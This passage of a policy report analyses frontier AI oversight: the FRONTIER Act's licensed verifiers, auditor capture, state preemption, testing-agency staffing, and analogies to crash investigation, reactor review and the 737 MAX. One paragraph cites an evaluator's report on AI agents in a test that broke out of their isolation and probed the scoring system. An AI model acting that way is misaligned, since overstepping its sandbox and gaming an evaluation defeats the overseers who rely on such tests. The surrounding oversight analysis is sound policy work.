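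*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Developers who chose to be certified would have gained some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The FRONTIER Act instead makes verification compulsory for the biggest companies and gives the legal protection to the verifiers.

The bill has three tiers of developer, and each tier after the first adds duties to those of the tier above it in the table. All three cover only companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

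| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
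| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

The annual auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, while an IVO would have to judge whether the framework was good enough. A company whose framework promised only one weak biology test would pass the audit by running that test. Probably only about five companies are in the top tier.

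#### How an IVO would get and lose its license

An applicant would send the Under Secretary a plan that covers its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep up with new models. To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would define independence by regulation, and so would again face the questions about research grants, cloud credits and former employers.

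A licensed IVO could ask its client for unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer. This would prevent the developer from asking for a softer version before officials saw the report, although it could still discuss the findings with the IVO during drafting. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

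The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence, misled the government about its plan, strayed seriously from it or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended a good enough fix that the developer then failed to make. This exception would give IVOs a reason to report problems in writing.

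Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licenses. The bill doesn't specify who could sit on them, bar developers' employees, or require members to disclose their ties. The panels would in effect be small advisory boards, with weaker conflict-of-interest rules than Senator Warner's board.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs. It would count the licensed firms, look for barriers to new ones and evaluate how independent they were from the AI industry. This is a useful check because the GAO answers to Congress, not the Commerce Department. But the first report might have little to evaluate, because it would be due within a year of enactment and developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable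 one got its license.

#### What an IVO would have to decide

The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an IVO thinks that a model would add $20 billion a year to the economy but also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 100,000 people, an average of 100 deaths a year. Whether the $20 billion is worth that risk is not a technical question. Government agencies make similar judgments when they regulate cars and chemicals, but the public can comment on their proposals and vote out the politicians who oversee them.

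Under the July bill, a private firm hired by the developer would make this judgment first. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for assessments and might specify how to weigh deaths against economic benefits, which would at least leave the hardest part of the judgment to a public official.

### When the developer chooses its verifier

The July bill requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO, so the developer would choose one and presumably pay it. The developer could then capture the verifier instead of the government. An IVO might depend on its client even more than Arthur Andersen depended on Enron, since a large accounting firm has thousands of clients. If there were five IVOs and five very large developers, each IVO might have only one client and could go out of business if it lost that client.

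In a hypothetical case, an IVO makes $10 million a year in profit from one developer. A harsh report raises the chance of losing that client next year by 20 percentage points, for an expected loss of $2 million. A lenient report puts at risk the IVO's license, which is worth $50 million in future profits. The IVO would make more money by being lenient unless the chance of losing the license was above 4%. To keep that chance high enough, the government would have to check verifiers' work fairly often, because catastrophes are too rare to expose a lenient verifier in time.

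The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, which might raise the chance of being caught well above 4%. But the bill doesn't require these checks, and they would be hard to do without money and staff.

Under the bill, a developer could not make an annual auditor's pay depend on the audit's results, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs does not include these limits. The Under Secretary would probably add them by regulation, but a later Under Secretary could weaken them. The bill also does not limit how many years a developer could keep the same IVO.

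Lawsuits would give an IVO little reason to be careful. People could sue an IVO over a catastrophe only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO. The sponsors had a reasonable motive for this protection, because without it one disaster could bankrupt any firm small enough to specialize in this work, and few people would start one. But it would leave losing the license as almost the only penalty for a careless assessment.

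The government may hesitate to revoke a license when there are few verifiers. In 2005, KPMG admitted wrongdoing over illegal tax shelters and paid $456 million, but federal prosecutors agreed not to take the firm to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared destroying one of the four remaining large accounting firms so soon after Andersen's collapse. With only three licensed IVOs, an Under Secretary might be just as reluctant to revoke a license.

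Supporters of outside auditing have still welcomed the bill. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements. Trahan's revision would address the biggest weakness by having the government assign verifiers to developers.

#### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator.

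The economists worked with the regulator on 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The experimenters assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements, without telling the auditors which ones.
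- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of their readings were falsely reported as meeting the standard. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance.

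Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest audit firms. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator tended to punish extreme violations, so those factories were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly.

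The treated factories received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy only some of them, as the comparison with the July bill shows.

| In Gujarat | In the FRONTIER Act, July text |
| --- | --- |
| Random assignment | The developer chooses any licensed IVO |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | The developer hires the IVO; the bill sets no fee |
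| Random repeat measurements | The Under Secretary may order extra assessments but doesn't have to |
| Higher pay for accuracy | No bonus; an IVO can lose its license for a bad assessment |

Having the government assign IVOs to developers would fix the problem in the first row, because an IVO that the developer can't dismiss has much less reason to please it. But if the developer still pays and can negotiate the fee, it could reward a friendly IVO with extra work or punish a strict one by paying late. A fee that the government sets and collects from all the developers would remove most of that pressure and cost the Treasury nothing.

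Assignment also gives power to whoever does the assigning. An assistant secretary who wanted to help a developer could give it the most lenient IVO every year. A lottery would prevent this, though it would work less well with three IVOs than it did in Gujarat. Everyone would soon know which of the three was lenient, and a developer would have a one in three chance of getting it. The lottery would also need exceptions, for example if an IVO's staff had just left the developer it was assigned.

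A pollution reading is easier to check than an IVO's report. An inspector can return to a chimney with another instrument, but no instrument can measure whether a safety framework is adequate. Some parts of an assessment can still be checked by repeating a measurement. If an IVO reports that a model refused 98% of requests for help with a pathogen, government testers can repeat the test. They could do this for a random sample of results and leave the broader judgments to discussion.

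The factories' response also supports Trahan's plan to let an official order corrections. Honest reports worked in Gujarat partly because the regulator could act on them. If the government assigned honest verifiers but couldn't order a developer to fix what they found, it would learn more about the risks without necessarily reducing them.

#### Verifiers in the states

Illinois's S.B. 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The federal bill would require assessments every six months, but it has not become law.

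California lawmakers considered licensed verifiers earlier, in SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The bill would have let approved private organizations certify models, and certification would have given a developer a defense in some injury lawsuits. That design has its own risk of capture, because a developer will pay more for a certificate that protects it in court and will look for whoever grants one most easily. The FRONTIER Act avoids this risk because it offers developers no such defense and leaves generally applicable state law in place.

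### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Skeptics distrust both the single official and the verifiers. They argue that a safety report, an audit and a legal department cost roughly the same whether a company has 200 employees or 200,000. The biggest developers can easily afford them, while a smaller rival may delay a model or sell itself to a larger one. Rules meant to control the leading companies then protect them from competition, much as Stigler described.

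A shortage of assessors would make this worse. Few people can assess a frontier model, and the largest developers could sign contracts with most of them. Under the July bill, a company that newly reached the top tier could have just 90 days to hire an IVO. If every IVO were busy, the company could owe up to $1 million for each day it went without one, although the Justice Department or a state would have to sue to collect.

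Skeptics want Congress to pass narrow rules, to pass rules that expire unless it renews them, or to leave regulation to the states and courts. A fixed end date would force Congress to reconsider a scheme that had started to serve the industry. But it would also make good verifiers harder to create, since few people would found a firm or leave a well-paid job for a market that might disappear in three years.

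The usual reply is that small companies are exempt. Rep. Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Readers can check this against the bill's thresholds.

He is right about the top tier. A company that has just reached that tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If an IVO and the staff to work with it cost $20 million a year, that is 0.6% of the company's annual AI spending. A rival that spends $30 billion a year would pay less than 0.1%. The smaller company bears a larger burden for its size, as the skeptics predict, but 0.6% is unlikely to stop it from competing.

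The middle tier looks similar. A company at its lower edge spends about $333 million a year on AI. If an audit and related paperwork cost $5 million, they would take up 1.5% of that spending, which is noticeable but probably tolerable.

The reply is weakest for the lowest tier, which has no minimum for revenue or spending. Training a model at that tier's threshold of 10^26 operations would still cost about $140 million on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. A company that can afford this can also afford a report. But chips get cheaper, so the threshold will cover smaller companies every year unless the Under Secretary raises it.

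The bill may also catch companies that adapt other people's models, because it counts the computing power for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a particular use). Suppose a startup spends $50,000 fine-tuning another company's free model, which was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. On one reading, the startup's version is a frontier model and the startup is a frontier developer. It would have to publish a report before releasing the model and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Congress probably didn't intend this, and a court might well reject it, but the startup's lawyer would have to warn about it. Counting only the computing power that a company uses itself would solve the problem.

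The thresholds may also place too few requirements on some powerful developers. A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier. One that spent $12 billion on a secret model and sold almost nothing would not have to hire an auditor or an IVO, even though its model could be as dangerous as OpenAI's.

An even bigger problem is that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The sponsors wanted the law to keep up with inflation and cheaper computing. But a company close to the $10 billion threshold would have good reason to lobby for a higher one, and if a friendly official raised it to $40 billion, a stricter successor could not lower it without a new law. Better training methods also let developers get more capability from the same computing power, so a dangerous model could one day fall below the computing threshold.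 The Under Secretary should be able to lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

The high thresholds answer most of the objection about cost, but they don't stop large companies from influencing the rules. Evidence on what those companies want is mixed. OpenAI supports the bill's audits, as the theory predicts. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, opposed a broad AI law in Connecticut and asked the governor to veto it. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If burdensome rules reliably helped big companies, their trade group would have less reason to fight them. The companies may prefer one light federal law to fifty state ones.

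### State law as a check on a captured federal overseer

Congress could guard against capture by leaving the states free to act. If a developer captured the Under Secretary, Illinois could still demand an audit. The developer would also have to win over several state governments, some of them run by different parties.

The July bill would remove much of this protection. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and control their own purchases. These limits on states were narrow enough for the consumer group Public Knowledge to support the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But disclosure, audits and incident reports are how people outside a company learn about its models, so state rules on these subjects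 matter most if the federal overseer fails.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected to this limit on states and to the bill's lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Like any member of the public, an employee could send the Under Secretary a confidential report of a serious incident. But the Under Secretary would not have to read it, and the bill would not protect the employee from being fired.

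State attorneys general could ask to receive developers' reports and could sue for the same penalties as the federal government. This would help if the Commerce Department ignored a violation. But if the federal attorney general filed a case about the same violation, states could not start new cases against that developer and would have to pause existing ones. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* criticized a similar rule in the June draft. The July bill lets a state's case resume if the federal one ends without a binding decision on the merits, but a weak federal settlement approved by a court might count as such a decision. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could sue it first and settle cheaply.

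Trahan's revision would set only a "floor", which stricter state laws could exceed. The tech industry's main objection is cost. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which states enacted 131 in 2025, so it is very weak evidence of what five developers would spend to obey an Illinois audit law.

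Companies and federal officials can pressure states too. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. But Connecticut's governor signed the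 law that CCIA had asked him to veto. States are therefore an imperfect check, but a developer has to win in every important state, because one large state holding out is enough to protect the public.

A temporary ban on state laws would do less damage than a permanent one. Even so, Fiefia criticized a three-year ban at the December panel because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The June draft had that time limit, but the July bill has no end date, so under it a captured federal overseer could keep the states out indefinitely.

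Courts are another alternative to a regulator. A jury is hard to capture because it hears only one case, and a judge can make a company hand over internal documents. But a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt. The victims also have to show that the model caused the harm, which could be very difficult if a terrorist had used several models along with ordinary textbooks. And a company can't pay more than it has. If a pandemic did $5 trillion of damage and the developer was worth $1 trillion, the most it could lose in court would be a fifth of the damage. Lawsuits could work well for the smaller accidents that the FRONTIER Act leaves out, but they are a poor replacement for checking the most dangerous models in advance.

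Trahan's floor would also require courts to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. Illinois requires an audit once a year. If the federal law required an assessment every six months, a developer could argue that Illinois's law was weaker and no longer applied. Illinois could reply that a second opinion from an auditor the federal government had not chosen made its residents safer. Congress could settle this by stating that a state may require an additional audit even if a federal verifier has already assessed the same model.

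## Whether a board can get the expertise without depending on the largest developers

A board, an under secretary and a private verifier would all need expertise. This can mean skill in building and testing models, access to the models, or knowledge of what happens inside a company. The developers' advantage is much greater in some of these than in others.

### Skill, access and inside knowledge

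Very few people outside the largest developers have trained a model at the greatest scale, but testing one is a different job, and some people who do it well work elsewhere. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people rank CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

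Government scientists know more about some dangers than the companies do. A developer can check whether a model answers a question about nerve agents, but judging whether the answer would work may require a weapons scientist with a security clearance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects CAISI to develop tests of this kind with other agencies, such as the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

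Congress could give a board access to developers' models by law, without hiring anyone. Under Senator Warner's bill, the NSA would receive developers' models and would have to run a secure testing facility for companies, federal agencies and "qualified independent expert participants". The bill doesn't list its Artificial Intelligence Risk Board among the users. But other agencies could use the facility if they covered the cost, so NIST could probably pay for tests on the board's behalf. The NSA could limit what researchers publish, to protect classified or proprietary information, so the board might not be able to disclose everything it learned.

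Access has been patchy even within the government. CISA still did not have Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP.

Testers also need time with a model. They have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed only because a question was faulty. This checking is harder for agents. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. The 21 days in Warner's bill may be too short for this work.

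Inside knowledge is the hardest kind for an outsider to get, but each company knows only its own practices. An OpenAI engineer may know little more than a professor about how Anthropic runs its tests, and a duty of confidentiality might prevent the engineer from telling the board much about OpenAI either. A right of access to companies' staff and systems, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, would cover every company.

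### What the government can afford

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The center also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so IFP puts its budget at about $15 million. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The table shows how many people different budgets could support at that cost.

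| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Most staff it could support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 28 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan | 42 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, for each year from 2027 to 2032 | 57 |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 77 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped center | 240 |
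| $100 million | The June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | 285 |

The real numbers would be lower, because a testing center also has to pay for computing power and outside contractors. IFP thinks a center with $26 million could run basic tests of the main risks but would have to drop many of its other tasks. The administration prepared its $27 million request before the release of Mythos. IFP treats that release as a sign that the government needs to do much more.

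Individual pay is a separate problem. The top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. That December, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would run its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 plus shares. That salary is for a senior job and isn't typical, but a federal testing center needs some people at that level. Paying 20 of them $555,000 each would cost $11.1 million a year, more than CAISI's appropriation.

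Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" instead of whole careers.

The government already has some ways around the pay scale, though they won't help much unless Congress also provides the money. IFP suggests hiring senior researchers through special scientific positions or outside the normal civil service rules. NIST can also appoint a limited number of "critical technical experts". Obernolte offered an amendment to lift the limit in H.R. 9363 but withdrew it, Roll Call reports. S. 3952 would extend NIST's authority to hire these experts through 2035, according to Congress.wiki.

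An agency can also borrow staff temporarily under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers universities, state governments and some nonprofits, but not ordinary companies. According to MeriTalk, S. 3952 would expand hiring authority while requiring audits of temporary fellows. Short stays suit a field in which knowledge goes out of date quickly, but they require a lot of recruiting, because a center of 40 people on two-year terms has to replace about 20 of them every year. Many of those who leave will go on to work for developers, so the rules for departing staff matter more than in an agency where people stay for decades.

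The government could also use research centers it already funds. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centers to check the benchmarks used under the June executive order. Liu worries that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. She names MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute among the candidates. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money. The centers would still have to show that their experience in defense and cybersecurity applies to frontier models.

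Money won't solve every staffing problem. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials were to leave for the White House, a large loss for such a small office. In November, the center still had no permanent leader. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

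Other technologists have also had reason to hesitate to take government jobs. At a House hearing that PYMNTS covered, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked how the government could recruit technologists after firing so many in 2025.

### What the British institute and outside evaluators can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best evidence that a government can build a strong testing team. It has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and almost six times the funding according to Transformer, or about eight times according to the AP. The funding estimates differ mainly because Transformer includes CAISI's loan, and both imply an AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. IFP estimates that the US government would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of its total budget.

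AISI has recruited experts without matching the developers' pay. In 2025, it advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for senior researchers, or roughly $190,000, which is close to the top of the American pay scale. Google DeepMind is also based in London, so AISI's recruits had other options. A large team doing interesting work with early access to models may attract people who would turn down the same salary at a small office whose director has just lost his job.

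In 2026, AISI tested several of the leading American models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that government testers can find problems without industry employees voting on their work. The documents are weaker evidence that CAISI found nothing, because developers write them and CAISI may have reported some weaknesses privately. They also can't show how many problems AISI missed. AISI can't require developers to hand over a model, so it depends on them for access, though not for expertise.

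The same is true of private evaluators. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can learn from detailed records. METR counted the agents, looked for their motive, and concluded that they seemed more interested in learning how the test's scoring system worked than in stealing the answers. Few people would have believed OpenAI if it had announced this itself. But outsiders who work from a company's records cannot easily tell whether the company has given them everything.

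Companies can also set terms for what evaluators publish. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. Some of METR's conclusions also relied on OpenAI's statements about how it had trained the model. In November 2026, the AP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could still limit outside firms' access and stop using them. A legal right to test models would therefore be much more useful if it came with a right to publish without the developer's approval.

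### How crash investigators use the manufacturers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a long-standing way to get knowledge from companies without giving them a vote. When a plane crashes, few people understand its systems as well as the engineers who designed them, but their employer may be at fault. The NTSB uses these engineers through what it calls the party system, which works like this:

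1. The NTSB puts one of its own investigators in charge.
2. It invites organizations that were involved and have useful technical knowledge to become "parties". These usually include the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes part by law. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party.
3. Specialists from the parties join working groups on subjects such as engines or flight controls. An NTSB employee leads each group. The members examine the wreckage, run tests and collect records together.
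4. The parties check the factual reports for errors.
5. NTSB staff write the analysis without the parties. A party may submit its own view of the cause, which the NTSB makes public.
6. The board's members, who work for none of the parties, vote on the probable cause and on safety recommendations.

In an air crash investigation, the manufacturer's engineer can explain what a damaged valve was supposed to do, and an engineer from the airline or the union can dispute that explanation, but the manufacturer cannot decide whether the valve caused the crash.

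The NTSB also punishes companies that break its rules. In 2018, it removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published its own account of the evidence, though Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. In 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown off a plane in flight, because Boeing had discussed the investigation with reporters.

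The party system still gives companies some influence, because they help collect the facts and can prepare their defense while doing so. *Safety in the Skies*, a study the NTSB commissioned from the research organization RAND in the late 1990s, warned that parties facing expensive lawsuits might not be reliable partners and recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts. The party system reduces the need for public expertise but doesn't remove it, because the NTSB must still have enough skilled employees of its own to lead the working groups.

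An AI board could have investigated the Hugging Face attack in much the same way. OpenAI's engineers would have explained how they had isolated the agents, and Hugging Face's staff would have supplied records of the break-in. Outside evaluators could have joined the working groups, and the board's own staff would have written the analysis. But crash investigators can take away wreckage and flight recorders, while most of the evidence about an AI agent is on the developer's servers. The board would need the power to order the developer to preserve its records, and the power to copy them before anyone could delete or edit them.

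The party system would need some changes for tests before release, because there is no accident to explain. A developer's engineers could help the board's staff run the model properly and check the report for factual errors. They would have no part in deciding whether the model was dangerous enough for the law to cover it.

### The reactor committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews work that government staff have already done. It has up to 15 members, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints for four-year terms. Most have been professors, scientists from national laboratories, or retired industry engineers.

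When a company applies to build a reactor, the commission's staff study the design and write a safety evaluation. A group of committee members then questions both the staff and the company, usually in public. The full committee discusses the case and sends the commission its advice in a letter. The commission decides, but anyone can read the letter and see whether the commission ignored it.

Congress made those letters public after a dispute in 1956. A group of companies wanted to build a new type of reactor near Detroit, and an earlier version of the committee said that nobody yet had enough information to be sure it could operate there without danger to the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power at the time, approved construction anyway and tried to keep the committee's report private. The next year, Congress wrote the committee into law and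 required it to publish its reports on license applications. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

Warner's board would also mix experts from different backgrounds, but it would have much less information. The reactor committee reads a full application and a detailed review by government engineers, while Warner's board might not even see the NSA's findings. If Congress let the board review CAISI's or the NSA's tests, members could spend their time looking for mistakes in them.

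A statute doesn't fully protect such a committee. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law allows.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA relied on industry experts much more than the NTSB or the nuclear commission did. It let Boeing employees do part of the government's job of checking that a new aircraft met the safety rules.

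The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every plane. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, it lets a manufacturer choose employees who approve designs and tests on the agency's behalf. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

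The plane's new features included software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so a faulty one could set it off in normal flight. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

#### What the inquiries found

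In 2016, while developing MCAS, Boeing raised the amount the software could move the plane's horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and let it operate at lower speeds. The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent certification documents to the FAA explaining the change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known.

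A House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

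The FAA lacked both staff and inside knowledge. Its engineers could have understood the risk of a stronger MCAS if someone had told them about the change. The employees who knew worked for Boeing, which wanted to finish the plane quickly and avoid expensive pilot training.

In January 2020, after the crashes, a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary still concluded that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA could not certify aircraft without it. The committee may have been right that the FAA could not do all the work itself. But the FAA could have done more of the work on the riskiest parts, including any system that could push the nose down without the pilot's command.

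#### What changed

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The agency must now approve the employees a manufacturer chooses and assign them FAA advisers, and managers who interfere with their work can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must review the most important new design features itself before it can delegate work on them. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. It returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

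The reforms have not prevented every safety failure. In January 2024, a panel blew off an almost new MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training and oversight of its factory workers, and also faulted the FAA's supervision. Because this was a manufacturing failure, it provides little evidence about the new rules for certifying designs.

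The MAX is a warning for any AI law that lets developers test their own models and report the results. The closest parallel may be the change to MCAS, because a developer can also improve a model, or give it new tools, after an overseer has finished testing it. If the overseer has to rely on the developer to decide whether the change matters, it could make the same mistake as the FAA. An AI law could require developers to report every change above a set size, and let the overseer repeat tests without giving a reason.

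### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The dispute over industry seats depends partly on whether government testers find serious problems that developers have missed. A third party could measure this fairly directly. Before the testers got a model, the developer would give the third party a sealed list of every serious weakness it knew about. The testers would then make their own list, and the third party would compare the two.

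Suppose the developer lists 40 serious weaknesses and the testers list 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The testers have found 10 that the developer missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many nobody has found. The testers found half of the developer's 40. If they also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 are still unfound. The true number is probably higher, because a weakness that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

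If government testers kept finding serious problems that the developer didn't know about, it would be hard to argue that a board needs developers' employees as members. If 29 of the 30 weaknesses the testers found were already on the developer's list, the government would be adding little, and the case for bringing in developers' engineers would be stronger. Even then, the engineers might be just as useful advising the board as sitting on it. To check how much they help, two government teams could test the same model, one with the developer's engineers and one without. If the team with the engineers did much better, a board would have good reason to use them as the NTSB does, but it still wouldn't need to let them vote.

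Recording when testers found each problem would also help. If most of the serious problems turned up after the fourth week, Warner's 21 days would be too short however skilled the testers were.

Outsiders currently can't make even a crude comparison for CAISI. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about this on June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), although the AP dates Congress's questions to August. A congressional committee could ask CAISI and the developers for their lists in confidence and publish only the totals, which would reveal very little that an attacker could use.

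## Whether conflict-of-interest rules change decisions

A board with excellent testers could still have members who own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Federal ethics law already restricts what they may do in office, and it would apply to a new federal board unless Congress provided otherwise. Researchers have studied how financial ties and job prospects affect drug advisers, securities lawyers and patent examiners, and their results give some idea of what these restrictions can achieve.

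### The criminal ban and its waivers

The main restriction is section 208 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that they know will affect their own finances. Giving advice counts as taking part, according to Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 208*, so an advisory board member can break the law even if the agency is free to ignore the advice. The penalty is up to one year in prison, or up to five for a willful violation.

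Officials must also count the interests of people and organizations close to them as their own. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a summary by the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), lists a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer and anyone the official is negotiating with for a job. OGE writes the detailed ethics rules for the executive branch.

How far the ban reaches depends on the phrase "particular matter". Under OGE's regulations:

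- A decision about a named company is a particular matter. A finding on one developer's model would be an example.
- A general rule is also a particular matter if it focuses on a small, identifiable group. OGE's own example is safety standards for trucks on interstate highways.
- A broad policy for a large and varied group is not a particular matter. OGE's example is a change in how taxpayers calculate depreciation.

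A danger threshold for the few companies that train frontier models resembles the trucking standards. A national plan to teach AI skills in schools would probably count as broad policy, even if OpenAI sold more subscriptions because of it.

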